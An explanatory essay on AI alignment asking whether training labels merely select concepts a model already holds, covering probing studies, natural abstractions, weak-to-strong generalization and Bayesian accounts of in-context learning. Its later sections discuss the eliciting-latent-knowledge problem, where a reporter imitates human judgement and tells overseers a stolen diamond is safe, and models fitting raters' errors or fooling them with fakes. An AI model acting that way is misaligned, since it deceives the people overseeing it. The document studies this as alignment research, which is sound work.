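# Supervision as Pointing at Concepts a Model Already Has

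## What it means for a model to have a concept and for labels to point at it

Supervision is the information people give a machine-learning system about the outputs they want, such as labels on examples, ratings of answers or demonstrations of a task. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, relies heavily on supervision, even though the labels people can supply are few and some are wrong. Many alignment researchers think this is a smaller problem than it seems. They believe a capable model has already formed concepts of truth, helpfulness and most tasks people care about just by learning to predict text, so supervision only has to identify the right concept, not teach it. Other researchers doubt that labels identify the right concept, that the concept exists inside the model in a form people would recognise, or that training changes as little as this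 view suggests. Much of the disagreement depends on what it means for a model to "have" a concept, a phrase people use for at least four different things.

### From text to a direction

Developers make a large language model in two stages. During pretraining, a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output) until the model is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. Post-training is everything after that. It consists of fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Most of the deliberate human judgement about what the model should do is introduced during post-training, and it amounts to very little data compared with the pretraining text.

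Between input and output, the model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations, with one list per layer of the network. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, each list has 768 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. Text with a lot of the property produces points far along the line one way, and text with little of it, or with its opposite, produces points far along the other way.

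Film reviews make a simple example. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, fed GPT-2 small template sentences in which the writer had either loved or hated a film, and recorded the activations at the adjective ("incredible", "horrible"). The crudest way to find a sentiment direction is to subtract:

direction = (average activation over positive adjectives) − (average activation over negative adjectives)

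A linear probe does the same job by training. It is a simple classifier that sits outside the model, takes the list of activations *a*, multiplies each number by a weight from a list *w*, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·a))

Training finds the weights that best separate the positive examples from the negative ones, and the resulting list, *w*, is a direction. The model's own parameters stay fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) gave these classifiers their name and used them only to measure how well a flat boundary separates two or more classes at a given layer.

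Tigges and colleagues tried five methods, which gave similar directions in the model's first layer. Their cosine similarities were between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and a random direction scored about 0.02 at most. One of the methods, K-means clustering, uses no labels. It sorts the activations into two clusters and takes the direction from one to the other. From 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, it produced a direction whose extremes made sense in ordinary web text. In a larger model, it produced a direction that worked on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. The direction also tracked negation. In 27 test phrases such as "don't doubt", the negated word changed sides along the direction 96% of the time between the first layer and the tenth.

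GPT-2 learned about sentiment without anyone setting out to teach it. The usual explanation is that sentiment helps the model predict text, since a review that opens with contempt will probably stay contemptuous.

Even in this easy case, the single direction does not capture everything. For *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to help write 3,536 texts describing the same events favourably and unfavourably, in different tones and for different readers. They found a shared sentiment direction in all three models they examined (Llama, Mistral and Gemma). But for a typical pair of texts, that direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference between the favourable and unfavourable versions, and part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. *A Survey on the Linear Representation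 Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to the idea that every feature is a direction, including the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle.

### Present, decodable, used, salient

A latent concept is a distinction that a model's internal activity tracks, whether or not its outputs reveal it. This tracking can be very weak, with the concept merely *present* in the model. The essay *Alignment By Default* describes a hypothetical simulation of a forest that follows every molecule. The simulation contains all the facts about trees, just as the forest does, and would correctly predict anything a tree does, but nothing in it marks off one set of molecules as a tree. Anyone who wanted to count the trees would have to supply a definition of a tree, and the hard part is specifying that definition in terms of the simulated molecules.

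*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves that a language model's activations hold no more information about, say, grammar than the sentence they are computed from, because processing can lose information but cannot add any. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations hold exactly as much information as the sentence. Training has little to do with this. So when somebody reports that information about truth is present in a model's activations, the natural reply is that the input contained at least as much of it, and the interesting question is how much work it takes to extract it.

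A concept is *decodable* when a simple probe can detect it in examples the probe has not seen before. The probe must be simple because a large enough one could learn the whole task itself from raw input. Researchers have not always been careful about this. *Probing Classifiers (2021)*, a review of the method, found that they took good probe results as signs of a representation's quality, of how readable its information is, or of how easily that information can be extracted. Decodability also depends on choosing the right category to probe for. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone", defined from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99%. Someone who had tested only for colour would have concluded that the model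 had no simple representation of the board.

Probing cannot show whether the model *uses* the concept in its own computation, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns. Testing that requires intervening on the model's activations. Tigges and colleagues, for example, deleted the sentiment direction from the activations of a model that was classifying film reviews. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy, which is good evidence that it used the concept.

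Other decodable concepts fail this test. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer networks on strings of nested brackets, where predicting a closing bracket requires finding the opening bracket it matches. A probe could recover the depth of nesting fairly well. Erasing the directions that the probe had found cost the harder versions of the network no accuracy whatever. Blocking the single link through which the network looks back from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cost about one. (Further interventions suggested that the depth directions do help set that link up, so "unused" can depend on where one cuts.)

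The gap also appears for truth, a concept central to alignment research. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) took a published truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the model's activations into thousands of smaller features. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped only about 12% with those that drove the model's answers. Removing features in both groups flipped the output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. A probe can therefore detect truth accurately on its test questions while depending largely on features that have little effect on the model's output.

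*Salience* is how readily a simple probe, a short prompt or a small change to the weights can select a concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with generated pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and that poem counted as the better one. The researchers ran an algorithm that labels data without human help, using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama and a prompt that asked only which poem was better. It did no better than random guessing. Any competent language model can tell whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing in the prompt indicated that this distinction mattered. A single sentence explaining the preference would presumably have fixed the problem.

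Pointing means giving a model just enough information to select one of the concepts it already has. Elicitation is the broader task of getting a model to use knowledge or skills it already has, rather than teaching it new ones.

### What selecting costs and what teaching costs

Pointing at a concept a model already has could take far fewer labels than teaching it a new one. Suppose a model has 1,024 candidate concepts, all equally likely to be the one the labeller has in mind. Singling out one of them takes 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power 10. A yes/no label supplies one bit if the question splits the remaining candidates in half, so ten correct labels on such questions would be enough.

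Now let each label be right only 70% of the time, with errors that are independent of one another and of the question. The most information such a label can carry is

1 − H(0.7), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Errors introduce H(0.7), or about 0.88 bits, of uncertainty per label, which leaves about 0.12 bits of information. At that rate, ten bits take roughly 84 labels. This is a minimum that only an ideal choice of questions and an ideal way of combining the answers would approach. But a crude procedure can work with about three times as many. It asks random questions on which any two candidates disagree half the time, and keeps the candidate that agrees with the most labels. The right candidate will agree with about 70% of the labels and each wrong one with about 50%, so some 270 labels are enough to keep the chance of a mistake below 1%.

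A learner with no ready-made candidates has far more rules to choose from. If it must find a rule that weighs 4,096 dimensions, there are 2^4,096 possible rules, even if only the sign of each weight matters. Choosing among them takes 4,096 bits, or about 34,500 labels of the same quality. Real weights also have sizes, and a network that starts from raw text must build the useful dimensions before it can weigh them, so learning from scratch takes far more labels than this.

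All of these label counts assume independent errors. If annotators' mistakes follow a pattern, as when they all misread sarcasm in the same way, the labels may fit another candidate concept better than the intended one. More labels would then only make the wrong choice more certain. The main objection to the pointing view concerns this assumption.

Candidate concepts are seldom equally likely, so a concept's salience can be measured by how few bits it takes to select. If a learner's starting bias gives a concept probability *p*, selecting it takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is 2 bits for a probability of one in four and about 20 bits for one in a million. Sentiment in GPT-2 is close to the minimum. Clustering found the direction without labels, so only one bit was needed to specify which end is positive.

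Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, built a measure of this kind for real fine-tuning. In their setup, two people have identical copies of a model. One sends the other the training labels in order, encoding each with the model's current predictions, and both update their copies in the same way after each label. Labels that the model already predicts with high probability take almost no bits to send. The measure is the total number of bits sent minus the bits that the finished model would need for the same number of new labels. This difference is the information that training moved from the data into the model, and it is about zero for random labels. The paper also describes how a single example can eliminate every hypothesis but one. This can happen with open-ended answers, where each hypothesis would produce a different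 answer, but a yes/no label carries at most one bit on average.

By this measure, drawing out an ability a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it one to comparable performance. *Bits That Count* reports many cases in which a few bits in one example were enough for a model to reach a large share of its best performance. Prior knowledge seems to be the cause. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model multiplication in a different notation cut the information a later task required by a factor of 10 to 100.

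In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes updates, often smaller than a kilobyte, that came close to full fine-tuning, though only with reinforcement learning on large models. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, and the models have billions of parameters, so such updates seem too small to contain a whole new skill. Researchers could check the answers on these tasks, however, so the results show that a very small update can select a skill the model already has when the labels are good.

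The difference between selecting and teaching becomes pressing once people can no longer judge a model's outputs. A person who cannot follow an argument cannot reliably label it as sound. If supervision has to teach soundness, the model is likely to inherit the labeller's limits. But if the model already has a concept of soundness and supervision only has to select it, labels on easy cases, or error-prone labels on hard ones, might be enough to get better answers than the labeller could give. Models already outperform people on some tasks. For example, pretrained models are far better than people at predicting a blogger's gender from a blog's text, and in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* neither prompting with weak human labels nor commercial post-training fully brought out that ability.

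## The case that supervision only has to pick out a concept

In 2020 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, asked whether AI systems might come to pursue human values if developers just kept adding data and computing power and using whatever training methods seemed to work. In *Alignment By Default*, he argued that this was plausible, though he put the chance at only about 10%. His reasoning is a good introduction to the pointing view because it separates the claim that a model will have the right concept from the claim that training will select it.

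### Why a model would already have the concept

Accurate prediction of people is only weak evidence that a model has a distinct concept of their values. A molecule-by-molecule simulation could predict people accurately, but it would not represent their values separately, just as a simulation of a forest would not represent its trees separately. Wentworth argues that neural networks differ from such a simulation because their capacity is limited.

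A network cannot track every molecule, so it has to summarise. A tree's size and location can make a detectable difference a hundred metres away, but the exact position of each of its cells does not, because the random motion of the air in between drowns out the effect. A natural abstraction is a concept that keeps whatever information about a thing matters far away, and that stays much the same whichever faraway place one considers. Using such concepts saves any predictor with limited capacity a lot of work. Wentworth's evidence is that image networks with quite different designs, trained on different data, often detect trees with a single neuron or a simple direction, without being explicitly trained to.

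In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth divided the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims: that many kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones humans use, and that they consist of information that is relevant at a distance. His mathematics mainly supports the claim about distance. The "telephone theorem" shows that in worlds like ours, where things directly affect only their neighbours, only information that survives each step almost perfectly can matter far away. The theorems did not yet cover minds and could not handle mathematical concepts such as groups, which Wentworth considers obviously natural.

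Chaos gives a physical reason to expect different minds to converge on the same concepts. Each time billiard balls collide, any uncertainty about their angles roughly doubles, so an error a million times too small to notice becomes noticeable after about twenty collisions. In a box of gas, this soon makes every detail except the total energy useless for prediction. *The Plan* (2023), one of Wentworth's yearly research updates, concludes that even a superintelligence has to use the same summary as a human physicist if its measurements are slightly imperfect.

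None of this means a network has to use natural abstractions internally. Wentworth said on the AXRP podcast that a system could encrypt its input, work on what looks like noise, decrypt the result and still perform perfectly. He expects training to favour solutions that keep working when the data or the parameters change a little, and he expects those solutions to use natural abstractions, but he has not proved it.

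Human values are a harder case than trees because they look like a collection of evolutionary accidents rather than something natural. Wentworth replies that a tree is also a collection of evolutionary accidents, yet "tree" is a natural abstraction. He argues that "human" should be one too, and that values should be part of what it summarises, as branching patterns are part of what "tree" summarises. On this basis, *Alignment By Default* gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will represent human values in some simple way. However, the evidence from networks is about trees and similar objects, and the extension to values rests on the analogy.

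### How a learner would come to use it

If a model already has the concepts, very little information might be enough to select one. Wentworth's example is a baby learning the word "apple". There are 2^1,000,000 possible images of a million black or white pixels, and a rule for recognising apples must classify each one as an apple or not. A learner with no prior idea of which rules are likely would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled images. Babies need one or two, so they must already have a short list of things that words tend to refer to.

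Something similar works in image-generating models. *Natural Categories Update*, an essay arguing for a strong form of the hypothesis, cites textual inversion, a technique that uses a few pictures of an object or artistic style to find the point in a model's internal space that represents it. The essay conjectures that this works for any concept that a few words or pictures could convey to a person who already knows it. It also predicts that people could transfer such a concept between networks, including from a weak AI to a powerful one. A commenter offered the less encouraging explanation that training on human-made material pushes networks to divide the world as humans do, and that this pressure is weaker for systems that learn by exploring on their own.

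Alignment lacks the accurate examples that babies and textual inversion work from, because any data about what people want is a proxy. Ratings, for instance, record what raters approved of, including answers that fooled them. Given enough clean data, a capable learner can fit the ratings best by modelling the raters and their mistakes.

Wentworth's solution is to "assume the data is crap". If the labels are noisy enough, human values explain them about as well as a detailed model of the rating process does. A network that already has a simple representation of human values can then score well by using it instead of building a model of the raters. It would be using "an actual model of human values as a proxy for our proxy".

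This requires data good enough to suggest the concept but not good enough to reveal how people collected it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right concept takes 10 bits to select and a model of the raters takes 60. If each label carries 0.12 bits, as with the 70%-accurate labeller described earlier, the learner can select the right concept after about 84 labels. If modelling the raters predicts each label slightly better, saving 0.05 bits, the savings offset the extra 50 bits after 1,000 labels. In the window between roughly 84 and 1,000 labels, the learner does best with the concept people intended, and beyond that it does best by imitating the raters. But if the model of the raters took only 12 bits, the savings would offset its extra 2 bits after 40 labels, before the learner had enough labels to select the intended concept. A model pretrained on human writing may well already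 have an idea of what people approve of, so Wentworth's warning that the window "may not even exist" is serious.

Wentworth gives this step a 10–20% chance, assuming that the network does represent values simply. Multiplying by the 70% chance that this assumption holds gives 7–14%, or about 10% overall, and perhaps half that in the long term. Wentworth most expects failure through deception, though not necessarily the deliberate kind, because developers who keep whatever seems to work will end up selecting systems that look as if they do what people want. In a 2023 restatement, which a commenter quotes under *The Plan 2025 Update*, Wentworth still gave the argument roughly 10% and still expected the part about natural abstractions to "basically work". So one can be fairly confident that a model has the concept and still doubt that ordinary training will point at it.

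### Truth and tasks as easier targets

Truth is a narrower concept than human values. In 2022 Collin Burns, who was working on a way to find truth in a model's activations without using labels, argued that it takes only a few bits of information to get a capable model to report its beliefs honestly.

The argument starts from the claim that tracking truth helps a model predict text, just as tracking sentiment does. If everything in a document so far is true, the next sentence is probably true too. Burns thought this would hold even for questions no human can answer. If a prompt lists many such questions with their correct answers, a good enough predictor should answer the next one correctly if it can, since every earlier answer was correct. To do that, it has to represent whether an answer is right, not just whether a person would accept it.

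Burns then drew on the tendency of neural networks to represent useful features in simple ways, often as directions. Truth also has a logical structure that few other features share. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and a search of the activations can look for something that behaves like this. (The sentiment direction in GPT-2 also tends to change sides under negation, so this test narrows the field without settling the matter.)

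Finally, Burns expected few candidates to remain. A model might regularly track what is true and what a human would say, but it would be unlikely to compute what Bill Gates in particular would think of every sentence unless the prompt raised the question. Burns guessed that choosing among the remaining candidates would take one to three bits, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably be manageable. Human labels on questions beyond human ability could not reliably supply even those few bits, since they record what a human would say. Burns therefore hoped to supply the bits without labels.

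Burns estimated a 75–80% probability that future models will represent truth in a simple way, even on questions beyond human ability. Much of that estimate depended on the qualification that developers could easily induce such a representation with a suitable prompt or a change in training. Burns also thought the argument could fail if current models represent only what a human would say, or if a superhuman model knows things it never connects to language, as a system that teaches itself board games does.

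The following year, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) extended the idea to tasks in general. It starts from the premise that strong pretrained models already represent the tasks that matter for alignment. If a model can write complicated code, the paper argues, "it should intuitively also know whether that code faithfully adheres to the user's instructions". The supervisor would then only have to elicit what the model knows, not teach it anything.

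This premise rests largely on intuition. Writing code that does what a user asked requires sensitivity to the request, but that sensitivity could be spread over thousands of small habits, with no single feature marking a program as faithful or unfaithful. In the terms used earlier, the concept would be present but not decodable. Burns and colleagues treat the premise as something to test. They fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models usually did better than their supervisors. They also recognise Wentworth's upper limit on data, since a model that fits unlimited weak labels perfectly will reproduce every error in them.

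### Selection as Bayesian inference

The argument has a mathematical version, which began as an explanation of in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. For example, if a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish".

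Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, imagine that some latent concept lies behind every document in the pretraining data. For a short biography, the concept might be the pattern of giving a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word, a model has to work out which concept it is dealing with, and it can treat a prompt the same way:

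p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt), summed over all concepts

Each example in the prompt shifts the second factor, the probability of each concept. Suppose the odds against the right concept start at 1,000 to 1, and each example is three times as likely under the right concept as under the alternatives. After seven examples the odds are about 2 to 1 in its favour, because 3^7 is 2,187. After twelve they are more than 500 to 1. The model learns the task only in the sense that it selects a concept it already has.

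However, prompts differ from ordinary documents. A real biography does not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and every such jump misleads a model trained on ordinary text. Xie and colleagues therefore require the right concept to be distinguishable, meaning that the evidence within one example against each rival concept must exceed the error that the joins between examples introduce. They measure this evidence by summing, over the words in the example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They prove that when this condition holds, the model's predictions become as good as possible as the number of examples grows. When it fails, the concepts that the model cannot rule out still lead to similar predictions, and the extra error is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the examples.

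The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly, that the right concept was among those in the pretraining data, and that the examples come from that concept. It does not cover wrong labels. To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but not when pretraining had included only one concept or when the prompts came from five concepts that pretraining had left out. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, which fits the theory less well, because the order of independent examples should matter very little to an ideal reasoner.

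Later work takes the same view. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a result in which the error is at most log(N)/τ, where N is the number of concepts and τ is the length of the prompt. Doubling the number of concepts therefore adds only log(2)/τ to this bound. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the idea to activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations directly. In its account, pretraining supplies the set of concepts, and in-context learning and steering both shift the model's belief about which one applies.

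Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, use this picture to analyse a weak supervisor. They treat the strong model as a mixture of concepts, each with a prior probability and its own rule for answering questions. The weak supervisor uses the right concept but answers badly, because its answers are noisy or its version of the rule is slightly off. The strong model should learn from the supervisor which concept to use, but not copy the flaws in its answers.

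In the running example, Falcon-7B, a small model, is asked to talk like a pirate and say who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answers in good pirate style but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. A strong model should learn the style from this answer but not the mistake.

In their mathematical model, ordinary fine-tuning cannot do that. They represent fine-tuning as fitting a single new rule to the weak labels, with a pull of strength η back towards what the strong model did before. If the supervisor's rule is off, the expected error is at least

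(1/(1+η))² × B_weak + (η/(1+η))² × B_strong + a further term that is never negative

where B_weak and B_strong are the squared errors of the supervisor's rule and of the strong model's original behaviour. With no pull (η = 0), the model inherits the supervisor's error in full. With a very strong pull, it never becomes a pirate. With η = 1, it gets a quarter of each error, plus the further term. Fine-tuning can only blend two wrong rules, and a blend of these two does not produce the right one. If the supervisor's errors are merely random, fine-tuning with no pull does reach the right rule, but it needs more data than it would with good labels.

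This conclusion depends on how Somerstep and colleagues represent fine-tuning. Their fitted rule doesn't use the strong model's list of concepts, but a real network might fit the labels by strengthening a concept it already has. They also discuss other theories from around the same time, in which different assumptions imply that plain training on weak labels can make a model perform much better than its supervisor.

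The alternative they propose puts some of the weak labels in a prompt, has the strong model answer the remaining questions afresh, and trains it on those new answers. The prompt selects the concept, and the strong model supplies the content. The expected error is then at most of the order of

d·σ²/m + Σ (α_k/α*) × e^(−n·ρ), summed over the wrong concepts k

The first term is the usual error from learning a *d*-dimensional rule from *m* new answers whose noise has variance σ². The second comes from choosing the wrong concept. It starts from how probable each wrong concept was relative to the right one (α_k/α*) and shrinks exponentially with *n*, the number of examples in the prompt, at a rate ρ that depends on the supervisor's quality. If the supervisor's rule overlaps half as much with the right rule, ρ falls to a quarter, and reaching the same certainty takes four times as many examples.

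The theorem makes some generous assumptions. It treats the examples in the prompt as independent, which the paper itself calls a strong assumption, and it requires the strong model to already have the right concept. It also assumes that the supervisor's rule has no overlap with any wrong concept. Under this assumption, a bad pirate may get facts wrong, but the mistakes never make it resemble another character, such as one who makes things up. Critics of the pointing view think the mistakes in human labels do make the labels resemble a wrong concept.

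In experiments with two OpenAI models from 2024, the two methods produced different results, much as the theory predicts. After fine-tuning on Falcon's answers, GPT-3.5 was asked for words that rhyme with "instruct" and promised in pirate style to help, but offered no rhymes. When the researchers instead put Falcon's answers in the prompt, GPT-3.5 named Paul Newman and still sounded like a pirate. Results in mathematics were more mixed. Training on the refreshed answers improved GPT-3.5's accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini gained little.

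### What the view predicts

The informal arguments and the Bayesian models lead to six predictions, each of which experiments could contradict.

1. A few labels, or a larger number of noisy ones, should bring a strong model well above the level of whoever supplied them. The view would be in trouble if performance usually stopped at the labeller's level, or if pretrained models needed about as many labels as models that start from nothing. Somerstep and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which the model must also beat its own performance without any weak supervision. Otherwise the labels may have added nothing.

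2. Strong models should reject their supervisors' errors, and stronger ones should reject more of them, because a better grasp of the intended concept makes the mistakes harder to fit. The opposite pattern, in which more capable models copy errors more faithfully, would suggest that they had selected "what the supervisor would say". Random slips are a weak test of this. Errors that follow a pattern are a much better one.

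3. Prompting should catch up with fine-tuning as models improve. If fine-tuning only selects a concept, a clear instruction or a handful of examples should be able to do the same. A gap that stayed wide in the largest models, on tasks that the prompt fully describes, would suggest that fine-tuning adds something. A small gap could just mean that the model needs practice with the answer format.

4. Narrow training should generalize along conceptual lines. If the cheapest way to fit some honest answers about chemistry is to turn up a general concept of honesty, the model should also become more honest about history. Changes that stayed within chemistry, or that spread to every answer of similar length and layout, would count against the view. The prediction applies equally to bad examples, so it is not simply good news.

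5. Pretrained features should survive post-training. A probe trained on the original model should still work on the finished one, and intervening on the same direction should still change behaviour in the same way. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, on which post-training mostly teaches a model how to present what it already knows. Finding that important new behaviour depends on features absent from the pretrained model would contradict it.

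6. Supervision should fail, or at least become far more expensive, where the concept is absent, as it did for the small networks that Xie and colleagues trained. Suppose a handful of labels worked just as well for a concept that pretraining could not have supplied. Success with few labels would then show only that large models learn quickly, and would be no evidence that they had the concept beforehand. The difficulty lies in establishing that a concept really is absent, since a model may be able to assemble a new one from parts it already has.

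## The objection that labels fit more than one concept

A model can have exactly the concept people want and still learn a different one from their labels. Labels rule out only the concepts that disagree with them, and "what the labeller believes" hardly ever disagrees with the labels. Critics who raise this objection may well accept that a capable model represents truth, but they doubt that training on human labels will select truth over human opinion, the concept most similar to it.

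### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave the problem its standard form. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system is a predictor, a network that takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to the owners. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond while a screen placed in front of the camera still shows it.

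To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the fake screen, so in some sense it has the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly about complicated ones.

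Two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator uses the predictor's activity to find out where the diamond is and reports this in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and predicted footage alone, and gives that as its answer. The two agree on simple scenes, but in the fake-screen case the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical footage, one with the diamond in place and one without it. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both.

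The labels cannot favour the direct translator, because they come from people. Both reporters fit the labels perfectly if the labellers never make a mistake, but the human simulator fits better if they make a few, since it reproduces the mistakes. Earlier the same year, Christiano argued in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) that a model that already predicts people can reuse that machinery to answer as they would, whereas it may have to build new machinery to put its own knowledge into words. One commenter pointed out that even true labels favour a model of people, because a question can be answered correctly in many wordings and the label uses the one a person would choose.

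Better labels help less than one might expect. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the result. The camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer checks only 12, 17 and 90 and misses it. A reporter that imitates this observer scores badly against the operator's label. A reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred, gets a perfect score but will still miss a trick that depends on physics no human knows. Christiano and colleagues also consider AI assistants that teach the labellers more about the world, but the reporter can still imitate the better-informed labeller and fail wherever that labeller would. They invented these worst cases to defeat each proposal, so the cases are weak evidence of what usually happens. Christiano put the chance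 that some method works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### Learning how people recognise a tree

Wentworth treats "tree" as a concept that almost any good predictor would find. Leo Gao (2023), in *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, argues that a model trained on text has more reason to learn something slightly different, the procedure people follow to decide whether a thing is a tree, because it needs that procedure to predict what they will write. Whether the thing really is a tree matters less, because a person looking at a convincing fake writes the same words as a person looking at a real one.

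People do, in some sense, mean real trees. One could define a real tree as whatever they would call a tree after learning all the biology they wanted to. Gao replies that this learning might never settle on an answer, or might take far too long, and that the resulting definition is much less useful for predicting what people write now. The same goes for human values. The model learns how people actually judge things, and a system that tries hard to satisfy those judgements can do so with fakes.

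Gao thinks that telling the model to report what is really there only moves the problem to the word "really", which the model also has to interpret and which it learned from the same text. Even a correct interpretation might not be enough. Gao imagines a person in a room with a computer that simulates a scene molecule by molecule. The person understands that you want to know what is really in the scene, but still has to work that out from the simulation. If training never required a network to do this kind of work, the network may not have learned how.

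Another commenter expected live feedback to help, because a model that earns approval by cutting down trees must learn which things in the world "tree" refers to. Gao answered that the approval still comes from a person, and a papier-mâché tree could fool that person.

Gao's argument is most convincing where nobody ever discovers the mistake. Pretraining gives a model some reason to separate truth from opinion wherever errors are eventually discovered. For example, if a papier-mâché tree goes soft in the rain and somebody writes about it, a model will predict that text better if it keeps track of what the tree was made of. Pretraining gives much less reason to do so where errors stay hidden, and those are the cases in which people most need an honest report. Gao is still somewhat optimistic that "really a tree" is useful to the model's own best picture of the world, or easy to derive from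 it, and accepts that the human procedure might be good enough for systems not far beyond human ability.

### What systematic errors cost

A calculation shows how quickly a labeller's errors can turn the labels against truth. Suppose a labeller judges computer programs and is right 90% of the time. The errors follow a pattern: the labeller approves every faulty program of a certain kind. A learner can explain the labels by "truth, with 10% of labels wrong at random" or by "what this labeller would say, with 1% of labels wrong at random". As with the fine-tuning measure described earlier, one can compare these explanations by how many bits it takes to record 1,000 labels for somebody who already knows the rule:

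truth: 1,000 × H(0.1) ≈ 1,000 × 0.469 = 469 bits

labeller: 1,000 × (−log₂ 0.99) ≈ 1,000 × 0.0145 ≈ 15 bits

The second figure assumes that every label matches the rule, so the 1% allowance for slips goes unused. If the labeller slipped on 1% of cases, the figure would be about 81 bits.

The learner also has to specify the rule itself. Suppose truth takes 50 fewer bits to specify, because the other rule has to include the labeller's blind spot. Each label reduces that lead by 0.469 − 0.0145, or about 0.45 bits, so truth stops being the better explanation after about 110 labels (about 129 with real slips). By 1,000 labels it is behind by some 400 bits, and an ideal reasoner would be practically certain that the labeller's opinion was the intended concept.

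More data of the same kind therefore makes matters worse, and making the labeller more careful helps less than it seems to. If 1% of labels are systematically wrong and the labeller's rule fits every label, a 50-bit advantage in simplicity keeps truth ahead for about 620 labels, which contain about six errors. At 0.1%, truth stays ahead for about 4,400 labels, which contain about four. So the advantage outweighs only a handful of systematic mistakes, almost regardless of how many correct labels surround them.

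Stopping training early is the natural response, and it has some support. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which networks fit simpler functions earlier in training, so a network might learn truth first and the labeller's blind spot later. Burns and colleagues did see strong models overfit to weak labels in this way. But it is hard to know when to stop. Developers usually keep the version of a model that does best on held-out labels. Here a model that had learned truth would score 90% on those labels and one that had learned to predict the labeller would score about 99%, so developers would keep the wrong one. Clean labels would solve the problem, but there may not be any for questions beyond the labeller's ability. Training can also stop too early. Labels that are right 90% of the time carry at most 0.53 bits each, so if truth takes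 10 bits to select, the learner needs at least 19 of them. The usable range is then roughly 19 to 110 labels.

The upper end of that range is proportional to how much simpler truth is than the labeller's rule. If truth were 500 bits simpler, it would remain the better explanation up to about 1,100 labels. To remain so up to a million labels, it would have to be roughly 450,000 bits simpler. If the labeller's rule is simpler, no amount of data will make truth the better explanation, even if the labels are perfect.

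Christiano and colleagues were fairly hopeful about errors in the data, provided that simplicity favours truth to begin with. They suggested penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is clearly worse than some alternative, which would remove differences of wording and many borderline mistakes. They also suggested looking for the labels that most influence how the reporter answers confusing questions. If only four or six mistakes keep the learner from answering truthfully, those labels should stand out, and people could recheck or discard them.

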